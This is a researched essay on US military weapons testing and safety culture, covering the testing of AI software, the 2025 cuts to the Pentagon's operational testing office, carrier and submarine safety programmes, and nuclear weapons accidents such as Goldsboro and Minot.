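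The cost estimate for the US Army's Future Combat Systems rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to more than $160 billion, and independent estimates exceeded $200 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel its manned vehicles, and the Pentagon ended the whole programme that June, after spending about $18 billion. Immature technology was only part of the reason. Gates also objected that the vehicle designs took too little account of roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

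Suppose each of the programme's 44 unfinished technologies had a 95 per cent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. The chance that all 44 would be ready is 0.95 to the power of 44, or about 10 per cent. An official could therefore find each one very likely to succeed and still approve a plan that would probably fail. The figure is only an illustration, because real technologies are not independent and engineers can drop or replace some of them.

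Testing exposed faults in some of the programme's surviving pieces. In early 2010 soldiers fired six of its missiles from a box on the ground, and four missed. As with the Sergeant York, officials acted on a clear test result, and the Army cancelled the missile a few months later. Reviewers had no such result for the 2003 decision because they were judging forecasts.

Major programmes still take a long time to develop. In its June 2025 annual assessment, GAO put the average time to deliver even a first usable version at almost 12 years. In December 2025 it reported that the Pentagon's test policies mostly did not require good practices such as involving testers early. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office says that by August 2026 the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations.

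### Testing software that learns

Testers cannot read a trained model's rules and choose cases that test each one, as they can with conventional software. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI, training twice on the same data may produce two different models.

The manual's main defence is to keep some test data secret from the developers. Developers may use training data to build the model and validation data to adjust it, and they share a further test set with the testers. The testers also hold a secret, independent set that has no items in common with the others. It must represent real operations and include faulty inputs and conditions absent from the training data. A model that has only memorised its training pictures should do badly on it. Testers are also supposed to add to the set over time.

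Testers then have to choose what to measure. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall, which can give very different impressions of the same software. Suppose a program examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are enemy rocket launchers. It flags 12 vehicles, and 9 of those are launchers. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 99.6 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would still have an accuracy of 99 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers, is 75 per cent, so a crew that fired at every flagged vehicle would hit three wrong ones. Its recall, the share of launchers that it found, is 90 per cent.

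Testers must also try the model inside the complete weapon and check whether operators can predict its behaviour and notice when it goes wrong. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the model's training data. Before fielding, the programme manager must set criteria that will trigger new tests. After fielding, testers help to detect changes in the incoming data, and to support alerts and a return to an earlier version if performance falls. These requirements cover most of what cautious adoption involves.

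The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not mature enough. Autonomous weapons that contain such software must still undergo the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires, but testers have no detailed procedure to follow. The manual also sets no pass mark. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service decides for itself how many samples are enough and which attacks to try. If the Air Force certified a program that predicts engine faults, the Navy would not have to read the results before testing it for ship turbines. Such duplicate tests take time and may not add much safety.

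### How many trials are enough

Serious failures should be rare, so testers often have to estimate a failure rate from trials in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that a program fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

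(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is an upper bound, so the true rate may be much lower.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14 in 100 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

A missile that succeeds in all 20 test firings could still have a failure rate of one in eight. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the number to about 47,000. Even that rate may be too high for software in heavy use, because a program that examined 10,000 vehicles a week would make about one mistake a week.

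The time needed for testing depends on what counts as a trial. A computer can run 30,000 stored images in an afternoon once people have labelled them. At ten live flights a day, 30,000 flights would take more than eight years. Testers could get 30,000 frames from 17 minutes of video, but the frames would show nearly the same scene, so they would amount to little more than one trial. The formula also does not account for conditions that testers left out. The Army, for instance, had not expected a Patriot missile battery to run for days without a restart.

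Developers change software often, and the calculation strictly applies only to the version they tested. Retraining a model to recognise a new truck may change its answers about old ones. If testers treat each new version as a new system, they need another 30,000 clean trials each time. That would be hard to do under the Pentagon's 2026 goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, because testers would have to run at least 1,000 trials a day.

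This is arguably too strict. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same stored data and examine only the cases where their answers differ. If there are few such cases, much of the earlier evidence probably still holds. This works better for an image classifier than for a weapon that moves and reacts, because the weapon's choices alter what it sees next. The secret test data also loses its value if developers learn after every attempt which items the model got wrong, since they can then fix those items without improving the model in general. Faster retesting is therefore possible, but it requires staff to build up fresh data and keep it from the developers.

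### The cut of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 15 military personnel and 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He ended contractor support within seven days and claimed the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon said they would return the office to the oversight role the law intended and place greater trust in the services.

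The size of the cut depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. Press reports from May 2025, including Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), put the total at 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The number of civilian posts later rose from 30 to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that land warfare fell from 19 posts in May 2025 to 5 in January 2026, while cyber assessment fell from 10 to 9. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, although it created new units for cyber and space.

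Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the remaining staff "will unquestionably fail at their mission". He suspected that the real aim of the cuts was to speed up projects such as the Golden Dome missile defence system. LaPlante said that contractors with experience of testing complex weapons were hard to replace and that AI would increase the need for them. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office but found it burdensome, and thought that "scaling it back might make some sense" because its work had expanded over the years. That is an argument for a smaller office, but not necessarily for losing most of its civilian staff within weeks.

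The clearest effect so far is that the office oversees fewer weapons. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years at around 240 to 265. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others left because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. POGO reports that the Next Generation Squad Weapon was among those removed from operational-test oversight. It includes the Army's first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family, whose failures helped persuade Congress to create the office.

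The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some in unfamiliar fields, and cited a lack of expertise in electronic warfare. When contractor support ended, they also lost access for about two months to test data that the Institute for Defense Analyses stored for the Pentagon. They also worry about the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on this route in February 2026. A service could choose the route to avoid operational tests, although nobody has shown that one has done so.

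GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any weapon that had. Some of its evidence comes from employees with an interest in a larger office, but the lost access to data and the shorter list do not depend on their opinions. It is also early to expect visible failures, since a weapon tested too little in 2025 may not see combat for years.

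The public will have more trouble finding such failures. On 30 July 2026 the Director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, leaving them open only to people with a military access card. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. The fear is plausible, since the reports describe faults in weapons that are in service, but anyone who wanted the old reports had years to copy them. POGO's Greg Williams argues that the law plainly requires the Pentagon to post them online.

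Congress responded to the cuts in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth in August to reverse the cuts and restore the reports, with answers due by 26 August. For AI, the length of the oversight list matters as much as the budget, because a service whose weapon is not on the list no longer needs the Director's approval for its test plan. The service must still follow DoD Manual 5000.101.

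## Carrier flight decks and submarine safety

Operational tests cover a small part of a machine's working life. Once a machine enters service, its safety depends on the people who run and repair it, often for decades. The best evidence that armed forces can keep machines safe in service comes from the US Navy, which lands jets on moving ships and sends submarines to depths where a burst pipe can sink them.

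### The flight deck

In 1984 three researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents. One of them, the political scientist Todd La Porte, had flown for the Marine Corps and persuaded the Navy to let the team aboard two carriers, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described a ship whose crew's youth and turnover should have made it dangerous. Many sailors were about 20, nearly the whole crew changed every 40 months or so, and half the officers left each year.

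The crew coped partly by checking one another's work. A landing jet's hook catches one of four steel cables, and an engine below deck absorbs the pull. Sailors must set each engine for the weight of the aircraft. Too heavy a setting can tear the hook off, and too light a setting can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. Four separate teams set the four engines, people in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen may be listening on the same circuit. Experienced listeners mostly notice when something sounds wrong rather than follow every word.

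By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million engine settings, without a wrong setting that cost an aircraft. If the settings were independent trials, the 3/*n* rule for clean runs would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. Across the whole fleet, experienced chiefs recalled six or seven serious errors in 20 years. The Enterprise's record took about 25 years of flying to accumulate, and no test range could have supplied evidence like it. However, crews did not have to report a wrong setting that somebody caught in time, so nobody knows how many there were.

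On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor had a duty to stop flight operations at once, without asking permission, if he thought something was wrong. Superiors might criticise his judgment later, but they did not punish him for a false alarm and often praised him publicly when he was right. Officers of different units negotiated the next day's flying among themselves, and a superior gave a direct order only when they could not agree. The carrier therefore only partly supports the view that a chain of command makes armed forces careful, because deck safety depended both on the discipline that rank imposed and on officers letting juniors overrule them.

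Carrier crews trained continually because newcomers kept arriving. Manuals recorded past mistakes but did not explain how to run the whole deck, so crews learned that at sea from long-serving chief petty officers. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew still passed its evaluation, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

The crews were also cautious about adopting new technology. Radar operators still logged data with grease pencils, and a ship changed a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement. One computer system installed on the Carl Vinson would have required almost complete knowledge of how the ship worked. Nobody had all of that knowledge, and much of it existed only in people's heads.

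Rochlin and colleagues wrote as guests of the Navy and called their conclusions preliminary. They watched flight operations, and *Organizing for Reliability* points out that these are only one part of a carrier's work and may not represent the rest. Rochlin and colleagues also warned that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, slow to admit when it wasn't ready, and that war would shift the balance between safety and effectiveness.

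In 2025 the carrier Harry S. Truman lost a jet under those conditions during its campaign against the Houthis in the Red Sea. On 6 May an arresting cable failed as an F/A-18 landed, and the aircraft went over the side. The crew had not installed a washer, according to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Without it, a connecting pin crept out of place over at least 50 landings and then sheared, as Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports. The strike group's commander wrote that people "at all levels of leadership were complicit" in the decay of the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command also cited low manning, insufficient training and the tempo of combat. A dozen people listening on a radio circuit can catch a wrong number, but that check can't detect a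 missing washer.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), the likely sequence began when a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. At Thresher's last shipyard visit, inspectors had tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its about 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in all.

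Within two months the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to a submarine's ability to keep water out and to resurface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. Inspectors certify the design, materials, fabrication and testing of every part that serves either function. Workers must leave "objective quality evidence", such as signed weld forms and pressure-test results, which the Navy keeps for the life of the boat. Even a perfect weld does not count as certified without these records. If a crew later opens a certified system for repair, the people who authorise, perform and check the work must all sign for it.

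Auditors check the submarine and the organisations that work on it. A certification audit samples one boat's records and installed equipment before sea trials. In a functional audit, auditors visit a shipyard, an engineering office or the Navy's own headquarters, read its procedures and watch people working. Shipyards and the fleet must also audit themselves. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot excuse it from a technical requirement. Only a separate technical authority can do that, and a third office runs the audits. With this separation, an inspection like Thresher's would no longer have to give way to the schedule.

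The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. Clarke Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine had been lost in its first 50 years.

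The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Early submarines were crude, and losses had already become rarer before the programme began, with three between 1945 and 1963, including Thresher. At that later rate, the Navy could have expected to lose six or seven more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. But the two earlier post-war losses followed a battery fire and a collision, which SUBSAFE does not address. Better submarines must explain part of the improvement. Still, no submarine is known to have repeated Thresher's accident, which the programme exists to prevent.

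SUBSAFE weakened in the 1980s. Audits found discrepancies, certified components failed, and a senior review group concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy, which had set up an independent safety and audit office in 1985, used these findings to tighten compliance. Every worker in the programme also takes annual training that includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

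It also helped that one command was responsible for the whole programme. By contrast, responsibility for the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, is split between the services that fly it and a joint office that manages it. In December 2025 Breaking Defense reported GAO's finding that these bodies had not fully responded to 34 known risks of airframe or engine parts failing. According to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), the Pentagon is working on the recommendations.

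### Accident rates in the air

Military aviation has a longer record and a common measure, the number of Class A accidents per 100,000 flying hours. A Class A accident is one that kills or permanently disables somebody, destroys an aircraft or does damage above a set cost, now $2.5 million. In fiscal year 2001, for example, the Army had 24 in 2,067,104 hours, a rate of 1.16.

The table gives the rate for Navy and Marine Corps aircraft. The figures come from Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety* and, for 1975 and 1997, from Air & Space Forces Magazine.

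| Period | Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 |
| 1953 | 51.2 |
| 1975 | 7.3 |
| 1997 | 1.9 |
| 1999–2003 | 1.89 |

Changes in the cost threshold over the years can't account for a fall of this size. Better machines account for much of it. Between 1977 and 1992, naval accidents with mechanical or environmental causes declined faster than those from human error. The services also changed how they learned from crashes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Aviation Safety*, they investigate a serious accident twice. A legal inquiry gathers evidence for lawsuits and discipline, while a separate safety investigation can promise witnesses confidentiality and immunity, so a mechanic can admit a mistake in time for other squadrons to check their aircraft.

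GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* noted in the 1990s that past studies had doubted the independence of accident investigators because of their ties to the command that suffered the accident. The confidentiality that encourages witnesses to talk also hides the lessons from outsiders. Congress pushed against this secrecy in a committee report attached to the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The report asked for summaries of nearly three years of safety investigations by 1 April, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will cough up summaries of three years of safety investigations* (2025).

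The improvement had already stalled by 2003, and more recent figures are mixed. *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (Toropin and Kessler, 2025) reports that the rate of severe accidents across the services rose 55 per cent between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, based on Pentagon data that covered only ten months of the final year. The number of Class A accidents fell from 54 in 2024 to 39 in 2025, the fewest since 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* adds that the Air Force had only 11 by late May 2026, its lowest rate this decade, although it had already lost 14 aircraft that year and the war with Iran had taken a toll.

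The Navy did worse, with Class A aviation accidents rising from 8 in fiscal year 2024 to 14 in 2025. At least some happened during the Truman's Red Sea deployment. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reports that the total leaves out an F/A-18 that slid off the Truman in April 2025 while the ship was dodging a missile, because the Navy recorded it as a combat loss. A rate that excludes such losses is a reasonable measure of flying safety but a poor guide to how well safety habits hold up in combat.

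Aviation is good evidence that armed forces can correct themselves over decades, but many people died while they learned. In 1945 alone, naval aviation had 13,201 serious accidents outside combat, which killed 3,171 pilots and aircrew.

### Normal accidents and Sagan's objections

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good management could prevent every such accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone in it is competent. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves no slack in which to stop one fault from causing the next. Thresher's last minutes fit his description well, since a leak disabled the power the crew needed to escape it.

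Perrow also saw a dilemma about authority. The people closest to a complex system need freedom to deal with surprises, but a tightly coupled system needs central control because people have no time to improvise separately. The carrier crews that the Berkeley team studied offer a partial answer, since they followed strict routines but let any sailor stop the work. Perrow could reply that the routines work because the dangers on deck are mostly familiar.

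Scott Sagan, whose evidence came mainly from the custody of nuclear weapons, objected to the idea that other organisations could copy such success. Leaders want things besides safety, and units compete for money and promotion, so a commander who reports that the ship isn't ready may lose out to one who says it is. Secrecy hides faults from people who could learn from them. Where superiors punish bad news, subordinates stop reporting it. The Truman's record supports much of this, because the strike group's commander found complicity among leaders at every level. Sagan has also argued that extra checkers can make each one less careful, because each expects another to catch the mistake.

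Evidence can't easily settle this argument. Perrow's followers can respond to any safe period by saying that an accident will happen eventually, and their opponents can say that any organisation that has an accident was not highly reliable. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both schools. One problem for both is that units can each do their work well and still cause a disaster together.

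### The Black Hawks of 1994

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The Americans and their allies had kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area since the Gulf War. The fighter pilots flew past the helicopters to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, and fired. The crew of an American radar plane supervising the airspace had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier in the flight, but nobody on the plane warned the fighter pilots.

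Written orders required fighters to search the zone before other allied aircraft entered it, but Army helicopters often went in first. Their crews also used the wrong identification code inside the zone and stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The Air Force court-martialled one officer from the radar plane, and the court acquitted him.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational scholar, attributed the shootdown to practical drift, the gradual departure of daily practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for an operation in which every unit depends on the others. For months or years the units rarely need each other, so each adapts the rules to its own work, and nothing goes wrong. When they do need each other for a few minutes, each assumes the others still follow the original rules, but none does, so an accident can happen without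 anyone being reckless that day.

Crews in both Snook's account and the carrier studies relied on habits that no manual records, and the results probably differed because of how often people had to work together. Deck crews and pilots meet at every landing, so a mismatch shows up within hours. Army and Air Force crews over Iraq could go a long time without testing their assumptions about each other, and every quiet flight seemed to confirm that the arrangement worked. Functional audits in the SUBSAFE programme are one remedy, because auditors compare what people do with what the rules require and can find discrepancies before an accident reveals them.

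### What a new AI system would share

Carrier crews practise the same task hundreds of times a day, in peace as well as war, and learn at once whether they did it properly. Crews using software that aims a gun at incoming drones could come fairly close to this, because they can shoot at cheap target drones every week and count the hits. Users of software that recommends buildings to bomb have nothing similar. They may learn weeks later, or never, that a building was wrongly labelled, and exercises can't show them how a real enemy will hide. Long periods without a visible mistake could mislead them, as uneventful flights misled the crews over Iraq.

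Stable equipment also helped. Arresting cables have worked on much the same principle for decades, although the aircraft have changed a great deal. When jets and angled decks arrived after the Second World War, crews had to relearn their work at sea. The Navy was then losing hundreds of aircraft a year, including 776 in 1954, according to figures cited by Flight Safety Australia. AI models change much faster than decks did. If the Pentagon meets its goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release, crews may barely learn how one model behaves before another replaces it.

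Responsibility for an AI system is often divided among the company that trains the model, the programme office that buys it and the military unit that supplies the data. The Pentagon could fix this by naming one owner. It could also copy SUBSAFE's repair rules by treating retraining like opening a submarine's hull, with signed records and fresh tests required before anyone uses the weapon again. These rules would give less assurance for AI than for submarines. An inspector can test a weld and know roughly what load it will bear, but examining a model's internal numbers gives no similar assurance about conditions outside its tests. SUBSAFE also works partly because it certifies so little. A programme that certified only that an autonomous weapon stays inside its assigned area and stops on command would be easier to enforce than one that certified good judgment about targets.

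The deck sailor's right to stop everything would be harder to transfer to operators of AI systems. The sailor can see a loose cable or a person in the way, but an operator who has only the software's label and a blurred picture cannot check the danger independently. Permission to object does little good unless the force also supplies another sensor or more time. Corrections could spread faster than they did on carriers, since engineers can send one repair to every copy of a program. But a new fault could spread just as quickly, and backup systems running the same software would then fail together.

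## Custody of US nuclear weapons

The American armed forces guard nuclear weapons more strictly than any other equipment. The United States has built more than 70,000 of them since 1945 and has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. If rank, written rules and formal tests make armed forces careful, the effect should be clearest here.

Nuclear surety is the official term for the measures that keep these weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. Its two aims conflict, because a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. A lock that stops a thief may also stop a crew whose codes have not arrived, so officers who worry mainly about a surprise attack have a reason to resist such locks.

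### Keys, locks and switches

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each person present must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, which could be launched only if two people turned their keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. U.S. Air Force doctrine also describes a personnel reliability programme, in which commanders watch for drug use, debt, illness and other signs that someone is unfit for nuclear duty. Weapons are also fitted with permissive action links, which the doctrine describes as locks that stop anyone arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code.

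Coded locks protect against thieves and rogue crews. To prevent accidents, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, developed a system of electrical isolation in the 1970s. They enclosed the parts that fire the weapon in a barrier that keeps out stray current. A switch in the barrier, the "strong link", closes only when it receives a particular pattern of signals that lightning or a short circuit would almost never produce. Inside the barrier is a "weak link", a part that is needed for detonation and fails early in a fire. The weapon should therefore become unable to detonate before the heat can damage the strong link.

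The U.S. Department of Defense also sets numerical limits. Until a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's life. In an abnormal environment, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. Testers cannot check either figure by trial. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about three million crashes without a detonation to support the second. Engineers instead argue from physics, for example that one part must melt before another, and test the parts. This is a good method, but it protects only against accidents the engineers have imagined.

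The safety record is limited evidence about the risk of an accidental detonation. The Pentagon has published a list of 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. If each accident had carried the same risk, that record would still be consistent with a chance of detonation as high as 9 in 100 per accident. Many of the early accidents are even weaker evidence, because the weapon's nuclear core was not installed. How each accident stopped short of a detonation matters more than the number of accidents without one.

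### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber with a fuel leak broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each. Three of the eight crew died. The plane was on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, later analysed why one of the bombs had nearly exploded. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms. One had no effect in the air, and the plane's break-up defeated two more. Jones explained that a disintegrating B-52 tends to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion", so the bomb went through much the same steps as in a deliberate attack. Its parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms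 engaged. The last safeguard, a switch the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

Four safeguards offer great protection only if they fail for different reasons. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a crash, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million crashes. At Goldsboro, one event removed every safeguard except the switch, which would leave a risk of 1 in 100 on these invented figures. Sagan describes this kind of common-mode failure.

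The dispute over how close the bomb came to exploding is mostly about how to judge that switch. Jones concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a disaster, and he thought a short circuit during a break-up could plausibly have bypassed it. Others answer that the switch worked as designed and that the crew had never armed the bomb. The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb buried itself in a field. The recovery team found its switch pointing to "arm". Engineers attributed this to the impact, which had moved the indicator without closing the circuit.

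Jones had no obvious wish to exaggerate the danger. Restricted Data (2013), a blog on nuclear history, explains that he was reviewing a popular account of the accident and found major errors in it, including an inflated yield for the bomb. He still judged the bomb unsafe for airborne alert. His judgment is the more convincing one, because a switch working once, under conditions nobody had planned for, is weak evidence that it would work in another crash.

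### Thule, 1968

The Pentagon kept the flights going after Goldsboro. In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft off Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs, two of which scattered plutonium over farmland. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed ending airborne alert that year, partly because missiles had made the bombers less necessary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, objected, and the two sides settled on four flights a day.

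On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers was circling near Thule, an American air base in Greenland, when foam cushions that a crew member had stowed by a heating vent caught fire. The plane crashed on the sea ice, and six of the seven crew survived. The conventional explosives in its four bombs detonated and spread plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The Pentagon then ended the flights, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

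In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan argued that the Thule crash exposed a danger in the warning system as well as in the bombs. The bomber was there to watch Thule's early-warning radar. If the radar station stopped transmitting, commanders could ask the crew whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or a cable had failed. But if the plane had crashed into the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would expect in a real attack. A bomb exploding there would have made the false evidence stronger. The backup had therefore created a new way for a mistaken war to start, and Sagan found no sign that planners had noticed.

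His evidence also shows that safety rules weakened under pressure. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service before the usual safety checks were complete. They kept launch equipment and codes together that should have been stored apart, so one person could in principle have launched a missile. Nobody did, but the two-person rule was weakest in the week when a mistake would have been most dangerous.

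### Damascus, 1980

On 18 September 1980 an airman doing maintenance in a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured the missile's fuel tank. The launch crew soon abandoned the control centre, so nobody could read its gauges. Strategic Air Command in Omaha directed much of the response by telephone. More than eight hours after the leak began, the fuel exploded, killing Senior Airman David Livingston and injuring 21 others. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but its safety devices kept it from detonating.

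The chain of command did not help much. It let distant officers consult experts, but it also made people at the silo wait for orders while the vapour built up. On a carrier's flight deck, by contrast, a sailor who sees a fault may stop the work. Similar authority at the silo would not have saved the missile, because the tank was already leaking, but officers there might have kept people farther away. What ignited the fuel remains uncertain, but one possibility is an electric fan that Livingston and another technician had been sent in to switch on.

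The warhead at Damascus did not detonate, though its design predated Sandia's isolation scheme. Three days earlier, a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles had caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Its weapons did not detonate either, partly because a strong wind happened to keep the flames away from them until a firefighter put the fire out.

### Who asked for the repairs

The engineering did improve after the accidents. Officials adopted the one-in-a-million standard in 1968, within months of Thule, and the first weapons with the new isolation scheme entered service in 1977. The Air Force retired its last Titan II missiles in 1987. A defender of military caution can fairly argue that this is how correction works in a field where nobody can run a full test.

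But the repairs were slow, and officers often argued against them. Sandia warned in 1974 that older bombs on alert aircraft might not be safe in a crash or fire. Robert Peurifoy, one of its engineers, spent much of the next 15 years pressing the armed forces, which preferred to spend on new weapons, to refit or retire them. In 1990 a congressional panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell found that only about half of the stockpile had modern electrical safety. That June the Pentagon took the type of missile carried by the Grand Forks plane off its alert bombers.

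Coded locks met similar resistance. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, after members of Congress had found weapons on allied aircraft guarded by little more than an American sentry. Commanders of the long-range forces worried that locks would delay or prevent a launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set its missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code. The Navy's ballistic-missile submarines had no comparable locks during the Cold War.

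Safety also competed with performance, and did not automatically take priority. The Navy chose a powerful but more sensitive conventional explosive for the W88 warhead on its Trident missiles, because a safer explosive was heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or load. Drell's panel criticised the choice. The Navy could reasonably reply that submarine warheads are not flown over towns in bombers, and that a shorter range would force submarines to patrol closer to enemy waters.

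Much of the pressure for safer weapons came from people outside the operational chain of command, such as Sandia's engineers, McNamara, Kennedy and members of Congress. This weakens the claim that armed forces are careful by nature. It is still consistent with the narrower claim that a military system can become careful when outsiders can learn about its faults and have the authority to demand repairs.

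### Minot, 2007

On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52. The plane was to carry them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the Air Force was collecting old missiles for retirement. All twelve should have carried dummy payloads, but six had nuclear warheads.

Minot stored missiles with and without nuclear warheads in the same bunker, and its crews had replaced the official schedule with informal arrangements. The staff who moved the missiles did not check the payloads properly, and the loading crew also missed the mistake. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried no nuclear warheads. The plane stood overnight at Minot and then flew south to Barksdale. About 36 hours passed before ground staff there noticed the warheads.

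The checks could not make up for one another's failures because they all depended on the same belief, that the missiles were harmless. As a result, nobody posted the special guards, applied the two-person rule or asked for the authorisation that nuclear weapons require. The electrical safeguards inside the warheads still worked, since they did not depend on anyone knowing what the missiles contained. The main danger was theft, or a crash that scattered plutonium before responders knew it was there.

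The Air Force punished the officers responsible and withdrew the nuclear certification of dozens of airmen. In March 2008 it learned that it had sent Taiwan fuses for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general that June and appointed a task force under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary.

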